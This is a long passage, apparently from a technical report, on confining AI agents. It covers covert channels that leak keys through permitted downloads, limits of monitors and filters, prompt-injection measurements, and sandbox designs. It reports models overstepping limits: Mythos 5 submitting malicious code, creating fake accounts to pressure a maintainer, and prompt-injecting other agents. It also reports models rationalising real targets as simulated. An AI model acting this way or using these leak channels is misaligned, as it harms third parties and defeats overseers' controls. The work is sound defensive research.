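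The graph of contacts also omits storage channels. If an agent posts a key on a public bug tracker, the attacker can read it by visiting the page, even if the code host never contacts the attacker. A complete graph therefore needs an arrow from each service to everyone who can read what it stores. Two isolated agents can communicate in the same way if both can read from and write to the same service, such as a shared package service.

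Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to confine it. Lampson called this total isolation and rejected it as impractical, since even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. The alternative is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The bill, for example, is a legitimate channel, and the customer can work it out from a published price list. For covert channels, the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate fake disk activity so that its behaviour matches what the customer specified.

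According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels carries an unreasonable performance penalty. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson had suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much a covert channel can carry.

### How much a permitted request can carry

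An agent behind an allowlist can still choose among permitted requests, and that choice can carry information. If the agent picks one of *N* requests and an observer can see which one, the observer learns up to log₂ *N* bits, regardless of what the request contains.

Suppose an attacker has published 1,024 packages on the registry and can see each download as it happens. The malicious instructions include the attacker's numbering of the packages, from 0 to 1,023. Each choice of package to download then transmits 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A 256-bit key takes 26 downloads (256 ÷ 10 = 25.6, rounded up). Each is an ordinary request to an approved server, so a proxy that checks only host names would allow them all.

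How much data the agent can leak through downloads depends on what the attacker can see. If the attacker sees only how often each package was downloaded, not the order, the agent needs 44 downloads to send the same key. If the attacker can't see the downloads at all, the agent can't send any data this way. The timing of requests can also carry data. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* describes a timing channel as one that uses when something happens rather than what happens. An agent allowed only one request can convey about 5.9 bits by choosing the minute within an hour at which to send it.

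At these rates, covert channels threaten small secrets such as keys more than large ones such as source code. A megabyte of source code is 8 million bits and would take 800,000 downloads at 10 bits each, which a simple limit on requests would prevent. An attacker who wants the code has little use for a covert channel if the agent can upload a whole file to an approved destination. A 256-bit key is small enough to leak quickly. A limit of five downloads would reveal at most 50 bits and leave 206 for the attacker to guess, but it would have to apply across all of the agent's sessions, so keeping the key out of the sandbox is easier.

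### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that there is a limit to what a proxy can enforce, however closely it inspects requests. The result covers every mechanism that watches a program's steps as it runs and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors belong to this class.

A monitor of this kind works under three restrictions. It evaluates each run without comparing it with other possible runs. It has no information about later steps, so it must stop a run as soon as the steps so far are unacceptable, even if later steps would have made the run acceptable. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. The rules that fit these restrictions are safety properties, which state that some specified bad thing never happens.

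"Never connect to an unlisted server" is a safety property, and so is Schneider's example, a ban on sending any message after reading a file. A monitor can enforce the ban with two states. In the first, it permits both reading and sending. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, where it permits reading but stops the program if it tries to send. Several monitors running together enforce all of their rules at once, so a company can add a file rule to a network rule without weakening either.

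A guarantee that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a service is a safety property, but a guarantee that nobody is locked out forever is not, because someone still waiting might get access later. Later researchers showed that monitors can enforce some rules beyond safety properties if they can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, not just stop the program. An egress proxy that alters requests has some of this extra power.

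### Whether a secret influences what leaves

The company's real aim is for no secret to influence anything that an outsider can see. Goguen and Meseguer gave this aim a precise form, called noninterference. Take any sequence *w* of commands from all the users of a system. Let *w*ᵤ be what user *u* sees after those commands, and let P(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from a group *G* removed. The group does not interfere with *u* if, for every possible *w*,

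*w*ᵤ = P(*w*)ᵤ

In other words, *u* sees the same thing whether or not the group did anything. The corresponding test for an agent changes the secret key, keeps everything else the same, and compares what an outsider sees. Because a language model usually picks its output partly at random, the test has to compare the probability of each output with each key.

The definition compares runs, so no single run can show whether a system satisfies it. Suppose the agent downloads package number 417. The download leaks part of the key if the agent chose 417 because the key's first bits encode that number, but it reveals nothing if the agent would have downloaded the same package whatever the key was. The proxy receives an identical request in both cases.

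*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) compares two systems that handle a secret bit. The first outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, choosing arbitrarily each time. The second always outputs the secret bit. The first satisfies the rule that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, because both 0 and 1 are always possible. The second violates that rule, but each of its runs is also a possible run of the first. A monitor that must allow every run of the first system would therefore allow the second. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule like this, which applies to a whole set of runs, a hyperproperty.

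The example also shows that a rule about which outputs are possible can miss a leak that a rule about their probabilities would catch. If the first system picks its three options with equal probability, its output matches the secret bit two times out of three, so an observer who sees many outputs can work out the bit.

A monitor can still prevent secrets from leaking if it enforces a stricter rule. Schneider notes that monitors claiming to stop information flow do this, and that the stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs. In the extreme case it forbids everything. The ban on sending after reading would stop the laptop agent from leaking source code, but the agent reads source code at the start of nearly every task, after which it could not download a library or push its fix. A destination filter has the same difficulty, because it can be certain that the agent's choice of request carries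 no secret only if it leaves the agent no choice.

Some designs protect secrets with less loss of function. An agent can download everything it needs before it reads anything confidential, and then work without a network. A key that never enters the sandbox cannot influence the agent's choices there. Systems that label data and track where it goes try to block only the requests that depend on a secret. All of these designs still require deciding which influences are acceptable, because a bug fix in private code is confidential and the agent has to send it to the code host.

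### Limits proved for prompts

A prompt-level restriction expresses the company's real purpose more directly than an allowlist does, and its wording covers even the covert download. But it has no counterpart to the reference monitor's requirements, because only the model applies it. Several papers try to prove that no prompt, training method or filter can fully make up for this.

#### Any behaviour that remains possible

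In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved within their theoretical framework that if training leaves a behaviour with any non-zero probability, some prompt will trigger it, and longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. They connect this result with attacks that persuade a chatbot to play a malicious character.

A simplified calculation shows how a long prompt can overcome a very small starting probability. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of a careful character and a malicious one, and the odds of the malicious one start at one in a million. The attacker writes lines that are each twice as likely to appear in text about the malicious character as in text about the careful one. Each line doubles the odds, so they are about even after 20 lines, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and about 1,000 to 1 in favour of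 the malicious character after 30.

The calculation depends on each new line having the same effect, and training could teach a model to discount such lines. The theorem holds only if the model fits the framework. It also shows that a harmful prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it or that the harness will accept a prompt that long. Still, a developer who wants a guarantee would have to reduce the probability of the behaviour to exactly zero, and no known method can verify that for a large model.

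#### Instructions and data in one channel

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, build a formal argument on the weakness that David C described, the lack of separation between instructions and data. They conclude that nothing inside the model's shared processing can guarantee that its decisions about refusing requests or using tools depend only on the meaning of untrusted text, not on irrelevant details of how someone encoded it.

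Part of the argument concerns how well anything can tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0.98, even a perfect classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. The rest of the argument is that untrusted text feeds into the same calculations that produce the model's decisions, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify correct behaviour for infinitely many ways of encoding a message.

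The proof of overlap is complete only for single tokens without context. A word such as "the" has the same initial representation wherever it comes from. Decisions depend on later representations, which reflect context, and Pant and colleagues assume that the two sets overlap there too. They consider this assumption mild, and successful attacks on many models are consistent with it. However, a developer could in principle train a model that separates the sets much better.

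The property they study is also weaker than security against prompt injection, so guaranteeing it would not be enough to make an agent safe. A model that followed every malicious instruction, however the attacker encoded it, would satisfy the property.

The theorem does not apply to designs in which something outside the model decides whether to authorise a tool. A network allowlist is such a design, because a proxy outside the model decides which servers the agent can contact. This exception covers only that decision. The model still chooses what to send to those servers, and an attacker's text can influence that choice as much as it could without the allowlist.

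#### Filters in front of the model

Instead of relying on the model, a developer can add a filter that rewrites dangerous prompts before the model reads them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that such a filter cannot have all of these qualities at once:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
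- It makes every output safe.

The core of the proof can be shown with prompts on a line, where each prompt's danger score equals its position and prompts below 0 are safe. The filter must leave safe prompts such as −0.1, −0.01 and −0.001 unchanged. Because the filter is continuous, it must also leave 0 unchanged, even though 0 is not below the threshold. The general proof extends this to any connected space of prompts, and the computer program Lean has verified it.

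A single borderline prompt poses little security risk. A stronger version of the theorem shows that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts stays unsafe if the danger score rises more steeply than the filter can compensate for. Bhatt and colleagues report finding this condition in both of the tested models that had unsafe prompts.

The easiest way to avoid the theorem is to use a filter that isn't continuous, such as one that rejects a prompt outright once it crosses a threshold. Many real filters work this way. Bhatt and colleagues exclude hard blocklists from their result, along with training, changes to the model's design, checks on outputs and human review. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts that does not need continuity. In that version, a filter that makes everything safe has to turn some different prompts into the same one. This loses information, but a developer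 may want to replace every dangerous prompt with the same refusal.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues more broadly that no set of guardrails can robustly enforce a policy against undesirable prompts. The argument extends, by analogy, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. It concerns guardrails that must also let acceptable prompts through, since a filter that blocked every prompt would enforce the policy but be useless. An allowlist avoids this difficulty because it only compares a name with a finite list and does not have to recognise undesirable requests.

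These results concern whether a failure is possible, not how often it happens. They could all apply to a model that disregards its instructions only once in a million tasks, and only experiments can measure that rate.

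## Experiments on instructing the model not to act

When only the model's compliance prevents an agent from taking a harmful action, measured failure rates range from about 0.1% to nearly 100%. Much of the difference comes from the source of the pressure to act and how clearly the prompt forbids the action.

### Prompt-injection benchmarks

A prompt-injection benchmark gives an agent text containing malicious instructions and counts how often the agent follows them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs one called Agent Red Teaming. Anthropic reports that single attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on this benchmark. The success rate rose to about 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker uses earlier failures to improve the next try. Rates may differ for the newer Opus models Anthropic has since released. Anthropic presents these figures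 as evidence for its model-level defences as a whole, which include training, classifiers and system prompts, so they don't show how much a written rule contributes.

Simple probability connects a single-attempt rate with a rate over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

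1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The benchmark's attackers succeeded less often than that, so their attempts either were not independent or did not have a constant chance of success.

Two opposing effects break the assumption. An attacker who adapts gets better with practice, which raises the total. But some scenarios are harder to attack than others, and a long run of failures is a sign of a hard one, where further attempts will probably fail too. Suppose that 5% of scenarios are weak, with a 2% chance of success per attempt, and that attacks on the rest never work. A single attempt on a random scenario still succeeds 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts, however, the attacker has succeeded in only 4.3% of scenarios, and further attempts can never bring the total above 5%. In Anthropic's figures, differences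 between scenarios presumably outweighed the attackers' learning. With a better attacker, learning could outweigh those differences, and the total could exceed 9.5%.

A low success rate is still not a bound, because it is an average over the attacks that testers happened to try. A real attacker needs only one attack that works and can then reuse it. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who plants a text where 10,000 agents will read it can expect about ten successes. Longer testing narrows the uncertainty only for similar attacks. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true rate for such attacks is below about 0.1%, but they learn little about kinds of attack they didn't think of.

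### A malicious request from the user

A well-made attack prompt can succeed far more often than the benchmark average. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, a researcher's email persuaded an employee to run a prompt that led Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

Twenty-five runs are enough to show that this prompt works reliably, with a true success rate probably between 80% and 99.9%. This is compatible with the benchmark's 0.1%, because an average over many attacks can be low even if one of them nearly always succeeds. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. Some contractors might have asked why a setup step needed to send keys to a stranger's server, but many people follow such scripts without reading them closely.

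Anthropic mentions no written rule against sending credentials. The exercise therefore measured how the model handled the request based on its training, and does not show whether such a rule in `CLAUDE.md` would have stopped some of the 24 uploads.

After the exercise, the team posted the prompt in Slack, Anthropic's internal chat, to discuss the result. Someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The attack had originally required deceiving an employee, but now the prompt could reach agents directly. The team added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would show whether any agent had picked up the prompt.

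### An incident without an attacker

An agent can also cross a limit without being attacked, because its task is hard and the permitted methods have failed. A written limit should work best in this case, since nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Across all the models, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in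 122 attempts at two challenges, according to the technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted a harmful change to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to accept it. It also tried to manipulate other coding assistants through prompt injection. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team made the discovery on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems.

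Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers had not told the model to stay off the internet, so the incident does not show a model breaking such a rule. The news site Cyber Daily quotes AISI as explaining that nobody had known whether models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their developers intend, needed explicit instructions not to deceive people. AISI had also mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which it thinks pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The incident shows what training failed to prevent under those conditions, but it took further experiments to find out what an instruction would have added.

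Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cybersecurity tests in which the prompt did mention the network, but wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The statement in the prompt did not block internet access, and it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

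Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. The models had far fewer chances than that to cause such harm. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected only 9.2 million for closer review.

### How much an explicit limit helps

The strongest evidence for written limits comes from OpenAI, whose agents attacked outside systems during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI then built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. The tasks came from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write a program that exploits a software flaw. OpenAI compared the short, generic system prompts it uses when evaluating research models with the system prompt and harness that Codex customers receive. The Codex prompt encourages the model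 to stay within bounds and prevent harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, the Codex prompt and harness could cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline.

OpenAI's account of the experiment omits the baseline attack rate and the number of runs, which both affect what the result means in practice. If the baseline was 50%, a reduction to 1% of that rate leaves one attack in 200 tasks, and at least one attack in 1,000 independent tasks is almost certain. If the baseline was 5%, the chance of at least one attack in 1,000 tasks is about 39%. The word "can" in OpenAI's account also suggests that the reduction was smaller in some conditions.

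The experiment also does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness, because OpenAI changed both at once. A harness supplies the tools and adds its own messages about the working environment, so it could have altered the model's behaviour independently of the system prompt. OpenAI's summary of the finding gives the same reduction, more than 100-fold, but refers to the ChatGPT harness instead of the Codex one, so it is unclear whether the company tested one product or two.

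Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested a single-sentence instruction in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They put GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, into simulated cybersecurity challenges modelled on recent incidents, including AISI's. Other language models generated the result of every command, so nothing reached a real system. Each scenario started late in a long task, after many failed attempts, with internet access apparently left on by accident. The standard instructions listed the network address ranges the agent was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet.

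The researchers used ten scenarios that had most often provoked out-of-scope behaviour in early testing. With the standard instructions, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the user's message, it tried in 4 of 49 runs.

The attack rate fell from 52% to 8%, a drop far too large to be chance. The new sentence only spelled out what the list already implied, but it removed one of the model's stated reasons for attacking, which was that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The model also reasoned that its attack was designed to be harmless, or that no other route was left, and the sentence does not rule out either argument. With only 49 runs, the true attack rate under the new sentence could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The scenarios were also chosen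 to be provocative, so attacks would presumably be rarer in everyday work.

Ordinary text from the harness can also weaken a limit. In 82% of runs on the ten scenarios with the standard instructions, GPT-6 Astra asked the user for permission to take a specific action. Nobody was there to answer, so the harness returned its stock reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after reasoning that the message was probably automated. An operator who relies on an agent to ask before exceeding a limit therefore needs to check what reply the agent receives when nobody is there to answer.

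Souly and colleagues consider the simulation the main weakness of their evidence. GPT-6 Astra often reasoned that parts of its environment were fake, and it sometimes used this to justify an attack. It was right in some cases and wrong in others. For example, it dismissed a file fingerprint as synthetic for being one character short, but the length was correct. The model might behave better on a network it believed was real, but it still ignored the limits of its task, which applied whether or not the targets were real.

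### Facts and prohibitions

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model in the most serious run of the July incident. They used compaction, a normal feature of long tasks. When a task's history grows too long for the model to read at once, the model writes a summary, and the harness replaces the earlier text with it. The researchers made such a summary just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

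The edits added as many as 16 clarifications. They stated or suggested, for example, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The attack rate did not fall as the number of clarifications rose. With all 16, Mythos 5 completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer in all 25 runs.

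In separate trials, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 the same text but asked it direct questions instead of letting it resume the task. With about four clarifications, the model usually answered correctly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. They suggest that its alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have enough information about that training to check.

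An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect than the facts. When the researchers added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, alongside the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, a reduction of 88%. One sentence achieved a similar reduction of 84% with GPT-6 Astra, though this similarity may be a coincidence because the tests used different models and scenarios. Both results suggest that operators should state which actions the agent must not take, rather than rely on it to infer the prohibition from facts about who might suffer.

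Three failures in 25 runs is still a high rate for a direct order, but the test may understate how well such orders work. The prohibition was a line in the model's own summary, and a model may give more weight to the system prompt or the user's message, where operators normally put limits. The summary also contained statements that contradicted the prohibition, and in at least one of the three failed runs the model reasoned about the contradiction before it took the prohibited action.

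Summaries can also spread mistakes. Mythos 5's unedited summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones before running any tests, but nobody would do that in an ordinary long task. A wrong guess early in a task can then appear later as an established fact in the same prompt as the rules the model is supposed to follow.

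#### Reasons that favour the task

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often answered no and gave poor reasons. The most common was that the project contained a `CLAUDE.md` file, which the model took as a sign that the test's designers had planted an AI agent there as a target. But many human developers have such a file because they use Claude. In other answers, the model cited dates in 2026 as proof that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

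Järviniemi and colleagues sorted these clearly invalid arguments into 15 types, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect.

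This pattern weakens any written limit that depends on the model's judgement. A rule such as "do not harm real people" applies only if the model accepts that the people are real, and Mythos 5 tended to decide they were not when the rule would have stopped it. The problem may also occur outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI examined internal Codex traffic from real work and found signs in 0.76% of it that a model thought it was in a simulation.

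### Differences between models

In the replays, six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Models had explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

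The researchers then compared eight models on all 100 simulated scenarios, all with cyber safeguards off. Five of the models are Anthropic's, and the others are GPT-6 Astra and two whose names begin with GPT-5.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
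| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rates should be read alongside the last column. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected an obstacle, such as difficulty creating an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might get past it. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of room for text before the test ended. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated.

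Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2% of runs, while the newer models recognised this possibility far more often. The newer models may have better judgement, or they may behave well because they suspect a test, and the researchers could not tell how much each contributed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of being tested. This matters to operators because good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test could disappear during real work.

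Anthropic's own replays agree with AISI's on how the models compare. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays restarted from a particular point in the original run, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic connects the behaviour to wider problems with how the model acts in evaluations, rather than to security tests alone, but adds that its internal systems would have flagged the attack immediately.

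Such detection may be less reliable when the model argues that its actions are acceptable. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a company monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made it look legitimate. Järviniemi and colleagues expect this will be a bigger problem if motivated reasoning becomes more common.

AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. In its summary of the investigation, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

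## Experiments on limits enforced outside the model

An attack can fool a model without causing harm if a rule outside the model blocks the resulting action. Several research groups have built agents on this principle and attacked them. In most tests, the rules stopped all or nearly all attacks, but the strictest rules also kept the agent from completing about half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The tradeoff between security and usefulness depends largely on whether a rule is based on which component is making a request, which operation the request would perform, or where the data came from and who may read them.

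### Separate components with fixed interfaces

A chat assistant can use apps from other companies, such as an email app and a file-storage app. Usually one model reads the descriptions and output of every app in the same prompt, so text from one app can change how the model uses another. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, gave each app its own process, memory and model. A task that needs two apps then goes through four steps:

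1. A central program, the hub, receives the user's request, plans which apps it needs and starts the main one.
2. If that app needs help from another, ordinary code in its process asks the hub. The app's model cannot contact the other app itself.
3. The hub supplies a fixed format for the request and the reply, and the code on each side drops messages that don't fit it.
4. The hub asks the user to approve the exchange, and adds a warning if the exchange was not in its original plan.

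IsolateGPT's hub makes its plan before the apps process any outside content, so an attacker's email cannot easily change the plan. In one demonstration, an attacker's email contained instructions for the model to send out a private document from the user's cloud drive and then delete the evidence. The attack worked on a comparison system in which the apps shared a prompt. It failed in IsolateGPT, where the email app had to request access to the drive.

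Wu and colleagues then ran 1,598 attacks with GPT-4 as the model. Against the comparison system, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning. Those attacks still needed the user's approval, so the 7.6% is not a failure rate, but it shows how much the design relies on people reading warnings. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, though a warning might make them more careful.

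Isolation did not reduce the quality of the results. Both systems gave the right final answer in 95% of tasks that required apps to work together, and in all the simpler app tasks. Isolation added less than 30% to the response time for three-quarters of requests. Tasks that used several apps slowed down more, from an average of 30 seconds to 65, not counting the time a person would take to answer permission requests. IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of the requests.

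The design does not protect an app from its own input. A malicious email can still take over the email app and misuse any abilities the app has on its own, although IsolateGPT asks the user before irreversible actions such as sending a message.

### Operations on websites and tools

A browser agent clicks and types on websites as a person does, often while logged in to the user's accounts. Rules about clicks don't work well, because a click at the same point on the screen can open an email or delete it. In *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent blocked from navigating directly to the site Hacker News searched for it and clicked on the result.

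ceLLMate checks the requests that the browser sends to a website's server, since a click can change the user's data there only by causing such a request. It works as follows:

1. The website's developers publish a list, called an agent sitemap, that gives the meaning of each important request. On GitLab, for example, one particular `POST` request means "add an SSH key", which would give the key's owner access to the account.
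2. The developers or another trusted party write policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition, such as a maximum price for an order.
3. A language model reads the user's task and the available policies, but no web pages, and picks the smallest set of permissions that the task needs. The user confirms the choice.
4. A browser extension compares every request with those permissions and blocks the rest.

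A $50 limit on each order would not stop an agent from placing two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's blocking in the worst case, where an attacker already controls the agent. The prompt injections in an existing benchmark succeeded less than 17% of the time against every model they tried, too rarely to test a defence well, so they replaced the agent with scripts that directly carried out the benchmark's 12 attacker goals on GitLab, including stealing access tokens and deleting a project. The scripts ran under the permissions for two harmless tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

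In tests of ceLLMate, three models chose permissions for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites, and more than 94% of their choices were exactly right in every category. Some errors left out a permission the task needed, such as renaming a list after creating it. Others granted too much, which would give an attacker more permissions to exploit. The researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes under ceLLMate. The checks added 7% to 15% to page-loading time, depending on the length of the sitemap, which is little compared with the time a model takes to choose its next click.

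When an agent calls named tools, the harness can check each call by its name and parameters, without a sitemap. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a policy engine for these checks, the Open Agent Passport. A signed record lists what the agent may do and its limits, such as the largest payment it may make. The harness pauses before each tool call while the engine compares the call with the record, and the harness runs the tool only if the engine allows it. The median decision took 53 milliseconds.

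The engine's public test offered a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group made 879 attempts and none succeeded. Attackers who can win money and adapt are a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. However, the two groups were not identical, and Uchibeke works for APort, the company behind the engine. Like ceLLMate, the engine does not judge the content of a permitted action. It also depends on the harness to call it every time.

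### The origin and sensitivity of data

An operation rule treats a comment that the user requested the same as one that a stranger's text prompted. Information-flow control can distinguish them by labeling data and carrying the labels along as the agent uses it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label: integrity labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels, which mark it as public or secret.

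In FIDES, the confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers (Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a text that combines them. For integrity, a text is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted.

The simplest policy labels the agent's whole conversation. Once the agent reads one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks any action with serious consequences. FIDES tries to save more of the agent's usefulness:

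1. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores them in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.
3. If someone has to interpret the text, for example to summarise it, a separate "quarantined" model does so. That model has no tools, so a malicious instruction cannot make it act.
4. If the plan depends on the text, the quarantined model can answer with only "yes" or "no", or with an item from a short list. A policy may accept such an answer, because one bit can hardly carry an instruction.
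5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels on the call and on its parameters.

A user can therefore ask for three emails to be summarized and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. The policy can require the recipient's name to come from trusted text while allowing the message to contain an untrusted summary. An attacker's email could still corrupt the summary but could not change who receives it.

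Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Attackers' instructions are hidden in the data the tools return. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent, both using GPT-4o. The percentages show how many tasks were completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
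|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The checks stopped the attacks in both designs, but they cut the basic agent's average completion rate across the four environments from 84% to 42%. FIDES with checks averaged 50%. Its lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a model better at reasoning.

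In many of the remaining failures, the policy was applied correctly. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. A prompt injection has the same form, and the label "untrusted" does not distinguish a real bill from a forged one. FIDES also does not guarantee noninterference. It blocks direct copying of secrets, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something about them from its decisions.

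#### Plans written before the data arrive

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes more of the agent's behaviour in advance. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete Python program for the task. A quarantined model processes any untrusted text the program encounters. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks any data policies before each tool call. An injected instruction can influence which of the planned branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in tests on AgentDojo, with comparable task performance.

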